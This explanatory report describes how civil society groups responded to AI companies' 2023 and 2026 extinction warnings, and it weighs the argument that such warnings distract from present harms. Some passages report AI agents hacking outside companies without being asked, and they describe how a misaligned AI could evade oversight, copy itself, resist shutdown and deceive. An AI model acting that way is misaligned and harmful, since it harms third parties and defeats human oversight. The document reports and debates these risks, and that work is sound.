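# How civil society has responded to AI companies' warnings of danger, and the argument that these warnings divert attention from present harms

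## What warnings about AI danger set off the dispute?

Since 2023, people who build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have warned publicly that their technology could escape human control and kill everyone. The warnings intensified sharply in September 2026. A researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic over the danger, senior colleagues backed him, and within days the heads of three rival companies agreed that development should slow down. Civil society, the organisations and people acting outside government and business, is divided over these warnings. Some accept the danger and blame the companies for it. Others argue that talk of extinction diverts attention from the harm AI already does, or that it helps the companies sell their products. Much of the dispute depends on whether the speaker ran an AI company, worked for one, had just left one, or had never belonged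 to one.

### The basic terms

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and *frontier AI companies*, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build them. Some critics dispute the term "frontier AI" because companies promoted it. *Extinction risk*, which many writers call "existential risk", is the possibility that AI kills all humans or permanently takes away their control of the future. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, and most accounts of extinction involve it. *Present harms* are the damage that AI systems, their makers or their users already cause, such as wrongful arrests, unfair decisions, sexual deepfakes and pollution.

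Fears of extinction start with how AI systems are trained. Developers adjust billions of numbers until a frontier system's behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals into it, so the outcomes it steers towards can differ from the ones they wanted. Researchers call the work of making the two match *alignment*. In a weak system, a mismatch is a nuisance that people notice and fix. It could be much worse in a system that outperforms people at planning and hacking, because almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running and has more computers and money. Correction and shutdown would therefore get in its way. Such a system could in theory evade oversight, copy itself and resist shutdown, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explained. It could then attack the infrastructure that people depend on or help to produce biological or chemical weapons. It would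 not need to hate humans to do this, if they stood in its way. The danger grows with *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones, perhaps faster than people can follow.

People could also cause a catastrophe by using an obedient AI system to design a biological weapon or bring down a power grid. Speakers who warn of "doom" often include this case, but they do not always say whether they mean misuse or an AI system that disobeys.

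### The open letters of 2023

In March 2023, the month OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The institute is a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology. The signers asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They described the laboratories as "locked in an out-of-control race" (quoted in Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*). They listed both near-term dangers, such as AI-generated propaganda and the automation of jobs, and more remote ones, such as the obsolescence of humans and a loss of control over civilisation.

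Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signers at the launch, and the number later passed 30,000. The academic scientists who signed included Bengio, who founded the Mila institute in Quebec, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari also signed, as did some people with a business stake, including Tesla head Elon Musk and the chief executives of two smaller AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. The letter leaked before its planned release, and the Future of Life Institute (2023) acknowledged that someone had maliciously added false names to the early list. It also conceded that the real signers did not all agree with the whole text.

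Two months later, the heads of the leading companies signed a warning of their own. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It does not call for a pause, a law or any other specific measure, which may be why such different people could sign it. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed, as did executives from Microsoft, but no leader from Meta did. Many of the other signatories were independent scientists, including Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google. Hinton and Bengio were the two most cited computer scientists in the world.

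The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), though not the one-sentence statement itself, included a line on the need to address harms people around the world were already experiencing. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, named malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks, and asked industry and governments to confront the threat to human existence as well.

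### Warnings from inside the companies, January to July 2026

People outside the AI companies continued to press for limits. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, the Future of Life Institute gathered more than 50,000 signatures in 2025 for a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities in all areas. But in 2026 the most prominent warnings came from the companies' own employees.

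Amodei (2026) began the year with a long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, on how to face the risks of powerful AI. He distanced himself from "doomerism", by which he meant both the belief that doom is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. He thought some of the least sensible voices had become the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, and had called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. In June two of his colleagues went further. Marina Favaro, who leads Anthropic's in-house institute, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, wrote that full recursive self-improvement was closer than people had expected and might increase the risk of humans losing control. In the paraphrase of 6abc's *Anthropic warns that AI could soon escape human control*, the industry needed to build a "brake pedal".

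Then came a joint statement from employees of rival companies. The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) reasoned in four steps:

1. The leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research.
2. Automation could speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems.
3. Society may therefore need a way to buy time, but competition presses every company and every country not to slow down alone.
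4. The technical and political tools for slowing everyone down together do not exist.

The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the means to slow down but did not yet ask anyone to do so, and their joint text does not use the word "extinction".

Individual signers were blunter in their personal comments below it. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, compared self-improving AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Laura Weidinger, a research scientist at Google, was concerned that a mindless race leaves no room for assurances about governance, safety or the public interest, and did not mention survival.

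An early copy of *Pacing the Frontier* carried 1,171 signatures. The count had passed 1,200 by 30 July, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and a later copy of the page had 1,386. Some signatories were more senior than the word "employees" suggests. Amodei signed, as did several of his co-founders and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The later copy also featured Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence. Sutskever wrote that the plan would work only if it was international, and that a bad version could make things worse.

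### September 2026

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the first of the month's warnings on 6 September, in a blog post called "An Alien Mind". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported his belief that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep growing its systems responsibly at full speed for much longer. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model yet, three days before the post.

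On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and gave his reasons on X. Coxon, 27, had spent three years training models, mostly at OpenAI. He wrote that people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out, and denied that this was a marketing stunt. He said many executives and senior researchers chose sensible-sounding phrases for the press but expressed fear in private. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

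Coxon accused both of his former employers, OpenAI and Anthropic, of "gambling with our lives", but for different reasons (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He thought that OpenAI's staff did not understand what was at stake for civilisation, and that Anthropic's staff did but raced anyway because they believed no rival would be as responsible. He urged researchers still at the companies to use the moment to call for different conditions.

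According to an interview he gave the next day, published as Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he had worked at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares would have vested. He therefore no longer stood to gain from a rise in Anthropic's valuation, though he still held equity in OpenAI. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. His charge of irresponsibility was aimed at the race itself, because he worried that people under pressure to race end up cutting corners.

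Similar resignations had happened before, but this one carried more weight because of how people who stayed replied. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" His personal estimate of the chance was more than 10% within the next decade. Hubinger believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies how to oversee AI systems, added that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) printed both replies. Marks, speaking for himself and not for the company, attributed the decision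 to keep building to commercial pressure and the fear that less responsible competitors would get there first.

Hubinger's estimate concerns systems that nobody has built yet. He rated the risk from existing models as "low", as Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* noted. The estimate is also a judgement, of the kind AI researchers call *p(doom)*, the probability of doom. Inside a company, a figure of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) pointed out, but almost nobody outside would board a plane with those odds.

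The published estimates also differ in what they measure. Hinton has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%, and Musk has gone as high as 20%. Amodei's figure is 25%, but for things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes short of extinction. Hubinger's estimate covers a ten-year period, while Axios reported no time frame for the others. A wider group had earlier given estimates of a similar size. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and 10% when asked specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI.

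On 9 September Paul Christiano, who had once led OpenAI's alignment research, joined the company's board. According to Axios, he expected humans to "permanently lose control" of superintelligence if they built it before alignment methods became more robust, and said most people could then die.

### Amodei's two essays

On Saturday 12 September, four days after Coxon's resignation, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace in his own name. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build the next ones. The second was that, during a test at OpenAI, a group of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks without constant supervision) had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of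 Hugging Face, a site for sharing code and models. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei worried that in six to twelve months a more capable group with the same flaws could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked machines and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that worse would follow as capabilities grew.

He proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier AI company gives an outside team lasting access like an employee's. The team checks that the company follows its own safety practices, reports incidents and helps to assess the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei compared this to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to it at once, whatever others did.
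2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of this are legally difficult and would need a government's support.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that the parties comply.

He wrote that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. He had seen little sense in a pause in 2023 because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Researchers would have learned little from them about dangerous models, he explained, and he likened the exercise to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show such behaviour, and in his view an extra year or two spent studying them could greatly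 reduce the risk.

His rivals agreed almost immediately. "Dario is right," wrote Musk, who owned the AI company xAI. Altman wrote "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" and promised outside oversight similar to Anthropic's, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. President Donald Trump disagreed, telling reporters on the Sunday that "very negative forces" were raising fears of things that "won't happen", and that he wanted to keep the American lead over China.

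Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) on 30 November, by which time Anthropic was a listed company. The sequel turned the three steps into an outline for legislation with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing. The risk assessments would cover models that a company trains or uses internally as well as those it sells. Government could block either kind if it posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

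The speed limit is the most novel part of Amodei's proposal. He wanted to prevent models from building their successors without any human intervention or understanding, but he did not object to companies using AI to filter data or speed up calculations on their chips, as they have for years. His proposed law would impose a waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of later ones. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reproduces the proposal at length.

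Anthropic's voluntary delays are shorter. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, according to the wording quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). Parekh (2026) reported in *AI* that the company also postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

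Amodei asked for less legal protection than a company might want on two points that matter to people with other worries about AI. He wrote that a federal law should leave US states free to go further in most areas, and that obeying it should not shield a company from liability for harm it causes through lack of reasonable care. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes both passages. Amodei still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build the technology first, its benefits are great, and he believed that people can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

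## Who has responded, and what does each group believe?

Most replies to these warnings differ on whether AI could cause human extinction and whether the companies deserve trust to prevent it. Amodei believes that AI could, and that the companies deserve that trust if they are supervised from outside. Few people in civil society share his confidence in the companies, and they disagree sharply about extinction. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for the US broadcaster NPR, accordingly described a range of competing voices and ideologies instead of two opposing sides.

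The responses fall roughly into four positions. *Present-harm critics* hold that the damage AI already does should be addressed first and that extinction warnings distract from it. *Extinction-risk campaigners* take the warnings seriously, want governments to slow, stop or strictly regulate development, and accuse the companies of racing. Other groups take a position between these two, distrusting the companies but accepting that the technology may be very dangerous. Finally, some officials and technologists call the warnings exaggerated and oppose new rules.

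### Present-harm critics

The present-harm critics set out their case within days of the 2023 pause letter. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper that compared language models to parrots because the models string words together by probability, without understanding them. The paper's four listed authors replied on 31 March 2023. They were Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major of the University of Washington, and Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face.

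Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to identify AI-generated media. But they objected to its talk of "powerful digital minds", which they regarded as a fantasy that distracted people from present harms. They said companies were exploiting workers and taking data on a huge scale to make products that enrich a few. They also said synthetic media were spreading prejudice and polluting public information, and a handful of people were accumulating power. They traced the letter's priorities to *longtermism*, the view that effects on the far future should dominate present decisions, and called it a dangerous ideology.

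The four critics' claim that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms was too strong. Its signers had warned about AI-generated propaganda, and the critics themselves approved of its remedy for synthetic media. Their criticism was more accurate on labour and data, which the letter did not address. Mitchell put the complaint about priorities more personally. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

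The reply also made an argument about blame that people still make today. If people describe an AI system as a mind with intentions, the system starts to look to blame when something goes wrong. Gebru and colleagues wrote that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders." They wanted laws that make companies disclose their training data and model designs, and that hold companies responsible for their products' outputs. They also wanted the people most affected to have a say, including immigrants who face automated border controls, workers traumatised by filtering AI outputs, and artists whose work companies had taken.

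The AI Now Institute, an independent research institute in New York, made much the same case in the autumn of 2026. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, separates real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims", as the institute's *Press* page puts it. She points out that the field of risk assessment already has rigorous standards and methods. In response to reports of rogue AI agents, her colleague Boyan Milanov blamed the companies for not applying standard cybersecurity protocols. His response applies the 2023 argument about blame to a new kind of incident. The incidents could still be serious under this argument, since a company can be negligent with a product that is also hard to control.

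Khlaaf has criticized Anthropic's safety policy from the start. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she objected that the company had always focused on future catastrophes and neglected harm from existing technology, such as ordinary chatbot errors. When Anthropic loosened the policy in 2026, she said it was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used for marketing. Extinction-risk campaigners also attacked the change, but because they had wanted Anthropic to keep its promises about catastrophe.

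The British campaign Pull the Plug published a harsher attack by Ioan Marc Jones, a freelance writer. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Jones (2026) accused technology executives of "criti-hype", a word Lee Vinsel coined for criticism that accepts and spreads exaggerated claims about a technology. Jones used it for executives who criticise their own products to make them look powerful. He complained that Coxon had hardly explained how extinction would come about, and that journalists repeated round percentages without asking where they came from.

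Jones also wrote that there is no evidence of recursive self-improvement. That is correct only for full recursive self-improvement, which Amodei agrees no system can yet achieve. Jones did think a rogue AI system could pose serious risks by building biological weapons or attacking critical infrastructure, and he worried that years of exaggeration had made the public less able to recognise a real threat.

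Other critics on the left focus on the companies themselves. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argued that stories about rogue agents attract press coverage and impress investors, while the companies' environmental damage is the greater threat. The news site Zeteo paired the essay with one by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks the danger of extinction is real. When New York's city council held a hearing on AI in October, the city's Democratic Socialists urged residents to testify about facial recognition, electricity bills and pricing algorithms. They argued in *Listen to New Yorkers Not Billionaires* (DSA Tech Action Working Group, 2026) that New Yorkers had no need to imagine future harms because they were "living them right now".

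The AI Now Institute and the media organisation More Perfect Union held this camp's largest gathering of the autumn, the People's AI Assembly, at Webster Hall in New York on 19 October. The queue stretched around the block, according to Gizmodo's *Zohran Mamdani Backs Major Expansion of New York's Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Students with signs against data centres, worried parents and some employees of AI companies attended. The audience booed a film of technology executives and booed Elon Musk the loudest. The speakers included the writers Naomi Klein, Karen Hao and Arundhati Roy, who called AI "capitalism's final destination" in an interview afterwards.

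At the event, New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, promised to press the state's governor to sign a bill restricting data centres. The governor had already paused new projects that use more than 50 megawatts of power, pending an environmental review. The bill would write the pause into law and lower the threshold to 20 megawatts. It would also require data centres using more than 5 megawatts to meet standards for renewable energy and labour. The case for such a bill does not involve the risk of extinction, although a limit on data centres could also slow the training of frontier models.

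Some AI companies had asked for exemptions from antitrust law so that they could agree to slow down together. Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, replied that a company needs no exemption to stop its products from hacking governments. Her argument does not depend on whether AI could kill everyone, and an extinction-risk campaigner could accept it.

Mamdani shows how loosely people fit these positions. At the Assembly he criticised the tendency to treat AI as "almost divine" rather than as a technology that people can understand. A month earlier, in the week after Coxon's resignation, he had called the danger "incredibly alarming" (Edwards, 2026, *Mayor Mamdani Joins AI Doom Squad*), though he was not very specific about what the city could do.

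### Groups that distrust the companies but accept the danger

The digital rights group Fight for the Future shares some concerns with the present-harm critics, having campaigned for years against AI in surveillance and warfare. But its director, Evan Greer, accepted the industry's warnings of danger on 14 September, two days after Amodei's first essay on pacing. In Fight for the Future's *Statement* (2026), she said that the public could not trust the industry to regulate itself, or really trust anything its "self-interested billionaires" say, but that people should believe them when they say the technology is dangerous.

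Greer called for strict rules that hold companies accountable for harm they have already done and prevent future harm. She said lawmakers should take advice from independent experts and affected communities, and should avoid rules that undermine open-source models or entrench the largest companies. She left open whether the worst would come from people using AI to kill each other or from swarms of AI agents. Either way, she thought unregulated AI threatened human rights and liberty, "if not humanity itself".

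Greer's belief in the executives' most alarming claim may seem inconsistent with distrusting everything else they say. Greer offered no separate evidence for the claim, but others on the left did. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, an article for the left-wing magazine The Nation, Futrelle (2026) listed a summer of incidents. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that its own agents had hacked four other companies, and Meta disclosed that its agents had hacked one. Most of these reports came from the AI companies, but the incidents had outside victims, so readers need not rely entirely on the companies' word. Futrelle concluded that people should be afraid and regulate aggressively. The hacks are evidence that companies can lose control of agents for a time, but much weaker evidence that AI could kill everyone.

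AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy organisation based in Germany and Switzerland, is more reserved about the danger. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp wrote that the organisation takes short-term and long-term risks seriously, including those from increasingly powerful models. But they rejected the emphasis on superintelligence and on *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a hypothetical system with general cognitive abilities. They also rejected longtermism and the approach to AI politics taken by *effective altruism*, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good.

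Müller and Spielkamp found three faults in this way of thinking:

- **Determinism.** People who treat AGI as inevitable argue about how to make it safe, and no longer ask whether anyone should build it, who, or under what limits.
- **False precision.** Researchers collect personal guesses about an unprecedented event and then calculate with them as if they were measured frequencies, like the results of coin flips. If even a 1% chance of extinction affects nearly endless future generations, the product outweighs every present concern.
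- **An illusion of neutrality.** Almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, so concentrating on it seems uncontroversial. But this way of counting leaves little weight for dignity, justice and other things that are hard to put into numbers.

The charge of determinism fits executives who announce that AGI is coming, but it fits campaigners badly, because they would have little reason to try to stop superintelligence if they thought it was inevitable. Yet Müller and Spielkamp cited Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 article demanding a shutdown of AI development as a pessimistic example of determinism. Their objection to false precision applies to any estimate of extinction risk, including Hubinger's 10%, because there is no record of past cases from which to calculate it. The part of their objection about endless future generations matters less to the warnings of 2026, because if Hubinger's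 figure were right, the expected number of deaths within a decade would be about 800 million, nearly all of them people alive today.

AlgorithmWatch suggested that present harms could themselves lead to disaster. Human rights violations might erode democracy, and weakened democracies might be unable to coordinate and so might fail to deal with existential threats. Müller and Spielkamp considered this route to the collapse of civilisation about as plausible as one caused by an AI system with the wrong goals. They criticised longtermists for neglecting it, but acknowledged that this criticism needed more empirical research. If the argument is right, even someone who cares only about extinction has a reason to work on present harms.

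In practice the organisation puts rights first. It develops methods for assessing how an AI system affects fundamental rights, and investigates data centres, algorithmic discrimination and the conditions of workers who train AI. It also studied chatbots before regional elections in Germany and national elections in Switzerland, and found that safeguards against election misinformation did not reliably recognise and protect regional candidates.

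### Extinction-risk campaigners

Many people outside the companies think the warnings are justified but the companies' proposals are too weak. One example is the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress. Writing for the group on 1 December, Lifland supported Amodei's proposals for risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators. But he thought making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The United States does not lead China by many years, so it could not slow down for that long without an international agreement.

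The group wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown with China. The pause would gain time and show China that the United States was serious. The group thinks American companies should resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, and even then should go as slowly as they could without falling behind. This demand is firmer than Amodei's, but it is still conditional.

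Lifland also estimated how much time each of Amodei's measures would gain. He used two milestones, the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work.

- A legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.
- Anthropic's voluntary wait of 14 days, if it continued throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay them by about two and four weeks.
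- Postponing one training run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the company's research would continue.

These figures are medians from the group's own model, and they are very uncertain. The estimate for the legal waiting period also assumes that the requirement starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model. Even so, the last comparison explains why a campaigner might be unimpressed by a delay that sounds longer than the 14-day wait.

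On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon was among the speakers. The crowd was small, but the criticism now came from people who had long considered Anthropic an ally. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". This is second-hand evidence about unnamed people, but it fits the wider break between the company and parts of the safety movement.

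The campaign has gained allies with other interests, including organised labour. Randi Weingarten, head of the American Federation of Teachers, helped draft a declaration of principles that the Future of Life Institute released in March 2026. The Verge (2026) reported that she found its outlook similar to her union's own "common sense guardrails". In September the institute invited the socialist senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, to the same assembly in Washington. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) listed human control of AI and individual liberty among the declaration's 33 principles. A union or a politician can endorse such principles without having a view on how likely extinction is.

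### The November statement on Anthropic

The broadest alliance came together against a single company, Anthropic. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organised a public statement, *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its most quoted words are "Anthropic is not a safe AI company", and it ends by rejecting the company's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". The statement acknowledges that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but singles out Anthropic because it presents itself as a safety company and, the statement argues, uses that reputation for commercial and political ends.

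More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to the centre's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Soares and the leaders of the protest group PauseAI and the campaign group ControlAI also signed. Several other signers are better known for work on other harms: the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, Mary Rasenberger of the Authors Guild and Meetali Jain of the legal advocacy group Tech Justice Law. Baburam Bhattarai, a former prime minister of Nepal, was one of very few signers on the statement's page with an affiliation outside North America and Europe.

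Some of the signers oppose each other in almost every other argument about AI. Émile Torres campaigns against what they call TESCREAL, a group of futurist ideologies that includes longtermism. Guillaume Verdon founded effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement whose supporters want AI built as fast as possible. Both signed alongside PauseAI. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything" but that they recognised the danger of a company that equates its own dominance with the greater good.

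People can sign whether or not they believe the warning, because the text accuses Anthropic of warning of a danger and racing towards it anyway. Those who believe the warning can call the race reckless, and those who don't can call the warning a sales pitch. A signature is therefore good evidence that someone distrusts Anthropic, but poor evidence of what they think about extinction.

The Center for AI Safety made three charges in its announcement, which Constantin summarised. One was that Anthropic warned about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. Anthropic did warn investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan. But this disclosure does not answer the charge, because the centre objects to the company racing towards a danger it acknowledges.

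The centre also accused Anthropic of weakening its Responsible Scaling Policy, the set of safety promises it made about developing more capable models. In February the company dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, arguing that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary on the forum LessWrong, concluded that the firmest promise now applied only when Anthropic was in the lead. The commentary supports the charge that the company weakened its pledges, but gives less support to the signers' claim that it did so "quietly", because it found Anthropic more explicit than before about keeping pace with its rivals.

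The remaining charge was that Anthropic had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills, though the signers accused it of lobbying for "self-serving regulation". A month earlier, someone had leaked a draft federal bill that the company had shared with a few congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft turned ideas the company had advocated for months into legal language and did not include everything it wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, argued that this answer was inadequate because a company that circulates a draft shows lawmakers what it would settle for.

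Anthropic's spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried to create a "race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful developer can also succeed commercially, and that it was still committed to that goal. The critics have interests as well. Thomas Wolf is a co-founder of Hugging Face, Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, and Verdon heads a technology company of his own. Having a financial stake does not make the critics' charges or Anthropic's warnings false.

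### Officials and technologists who call the warnings exaggerated

President Trump had told reporters that the feared events "won't happen", and he went further in a social media post in September. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also said that a "sick conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleased only China, as Gizmodo reported. Vice President JD Vance dismissed AI regulation the same month, judging by the web address of a Guardian report linked in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026).

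Trump and the present-harm critics both doubt the extinction warnings, but they draw opposite conclusions. The critics fear that lawmakers will listen to the companies and neglect people AI is already harming, so they want more regulation, aimed at those harms. Trump's supporters want less regulation because they fear that American companies will lose their lead over China if they slow down at all. The two sides disagree most directly over data centres. Mamdani wants a stricter moratorium on them, while Trump counts opposition to them as part of the conspiracy. At the People's AI Assembly, Mamdani complained that talk of an arms race with China pushes "humanistic concern" aside.

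Conservatives who reject the warnings do not necessarily trust Anthropic, the company behind many of them. In *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, a report for the conservative Washington Examiner, Crozier (2026) alleged that Anthropic's allies back organisations that warn about AI. Some critics who focus on present harms also suspect that the warnings serve a company's interests, but they would impose stricter rules on the company, while opponents of regulation would ignore the warnings.

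People who doubt that AI will cause extinction do not have to support either policy. Franzen, a technology journalist at VentureBeat, worried less about AI killing all of humanity than about some people using it "to oppress, hurt and kill their fellow humans". Greer had a similar fear, although she also accepted that AI agents might do immense harm themselves.

| Position | Is extinction risk real? | Do they trust the companies? | What do they want? |
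|---|---|---|---|
| Present-harm critics, such as the AI Now Institute and DAIR | Mostly doubtful | No | Accountability for harm that AI already does |
| Groups in between, such as Fight for the Future and AlgorithmWatch | Possible, and worth taking seriously | No | Rules for present and future harm, written without deference to the companies |
| Extinction-risk campaigners, such as the AI Futures Project and PauseAI | Yes | No | A pause, a ban on recursive self-improvement or an international slowdown |
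| Opponents of new rules, such as Trump and Vance | No, or exaggerated | Enough to leave the industry largely free, though some distrust Anthropic | Fast development and a lead over China |

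## What is the argument that talk of extinction diverts attention from present harms?

Critics of the extinction warnings often make their objection in one line. AI companies are "saying 'look over here,' never mind the environmental destruction and the labour exploitation", Emily Bender told the BBC, in a remark that appears in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Her remark is a short form of the *diversion claim*, which holds that attention to extinction risk reduces the attention, law-making or money that present harms receive. The full argument has four steps:

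1. People and institutions have limited attention, time and money.
2. Extinction warnings take a share of these.
3. That share would otherwise have gone to present harms.
4. Present harms therefore get less action than they would have had.

Few people would dispute step 1, and step 2 is plainly true in a month like September 2026. Step 3 is much harder to establish, because a newspaper that makes room for a story about rogue AI may cut one about football or taxes and keep its reporting on facial recognition. Step 4 holds only if attention leads to action, but a problem can get heavy coverage for years without anyone passing a law about it.

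### What the main versions assume

The most detailed version is *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues, which the magazine Noema published in July 2023. Three of the four writers were academics in Montreal and the fourth was a vice president at Google. They concentrated on step 1. They wrote that governments pass only so many laws a year, academics cannot study every risk, and funders have to choose. People also take cues from each other about what deserves attention, so public debate tends to settle on one subject at a time. They concluded that making extinction a global priority "necessarily implies" diverting attention and resources from problems such as biased decisions, lost privacy and the effects of AI on workers.

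That conclusion is too strong. If attention is finite, extinction warnings must take it from something, but not necessarily from present AI harms. Richards and colleagues' list of subjects likely to lose attention includes climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration crises. If the warnings displaced only those subjects, the diversion claim would be false.

They also claimed that work on extinction may get in the way of work on known harms, but not the reverse. They thought a rogue AI would first need things like a fully automated economy or control of weapons, and that people would have chances to intervene along the way. Work on present problems such as manipulation and military AI would therefore also reduce the risk of extinction. Limited attention alone cannot explain the asymmetry, because time spent on bias is also time not spent on extinction. Someone who expects the danger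 to come from AI systems that hack computers and build their own successors therefore has less reason to accept it.

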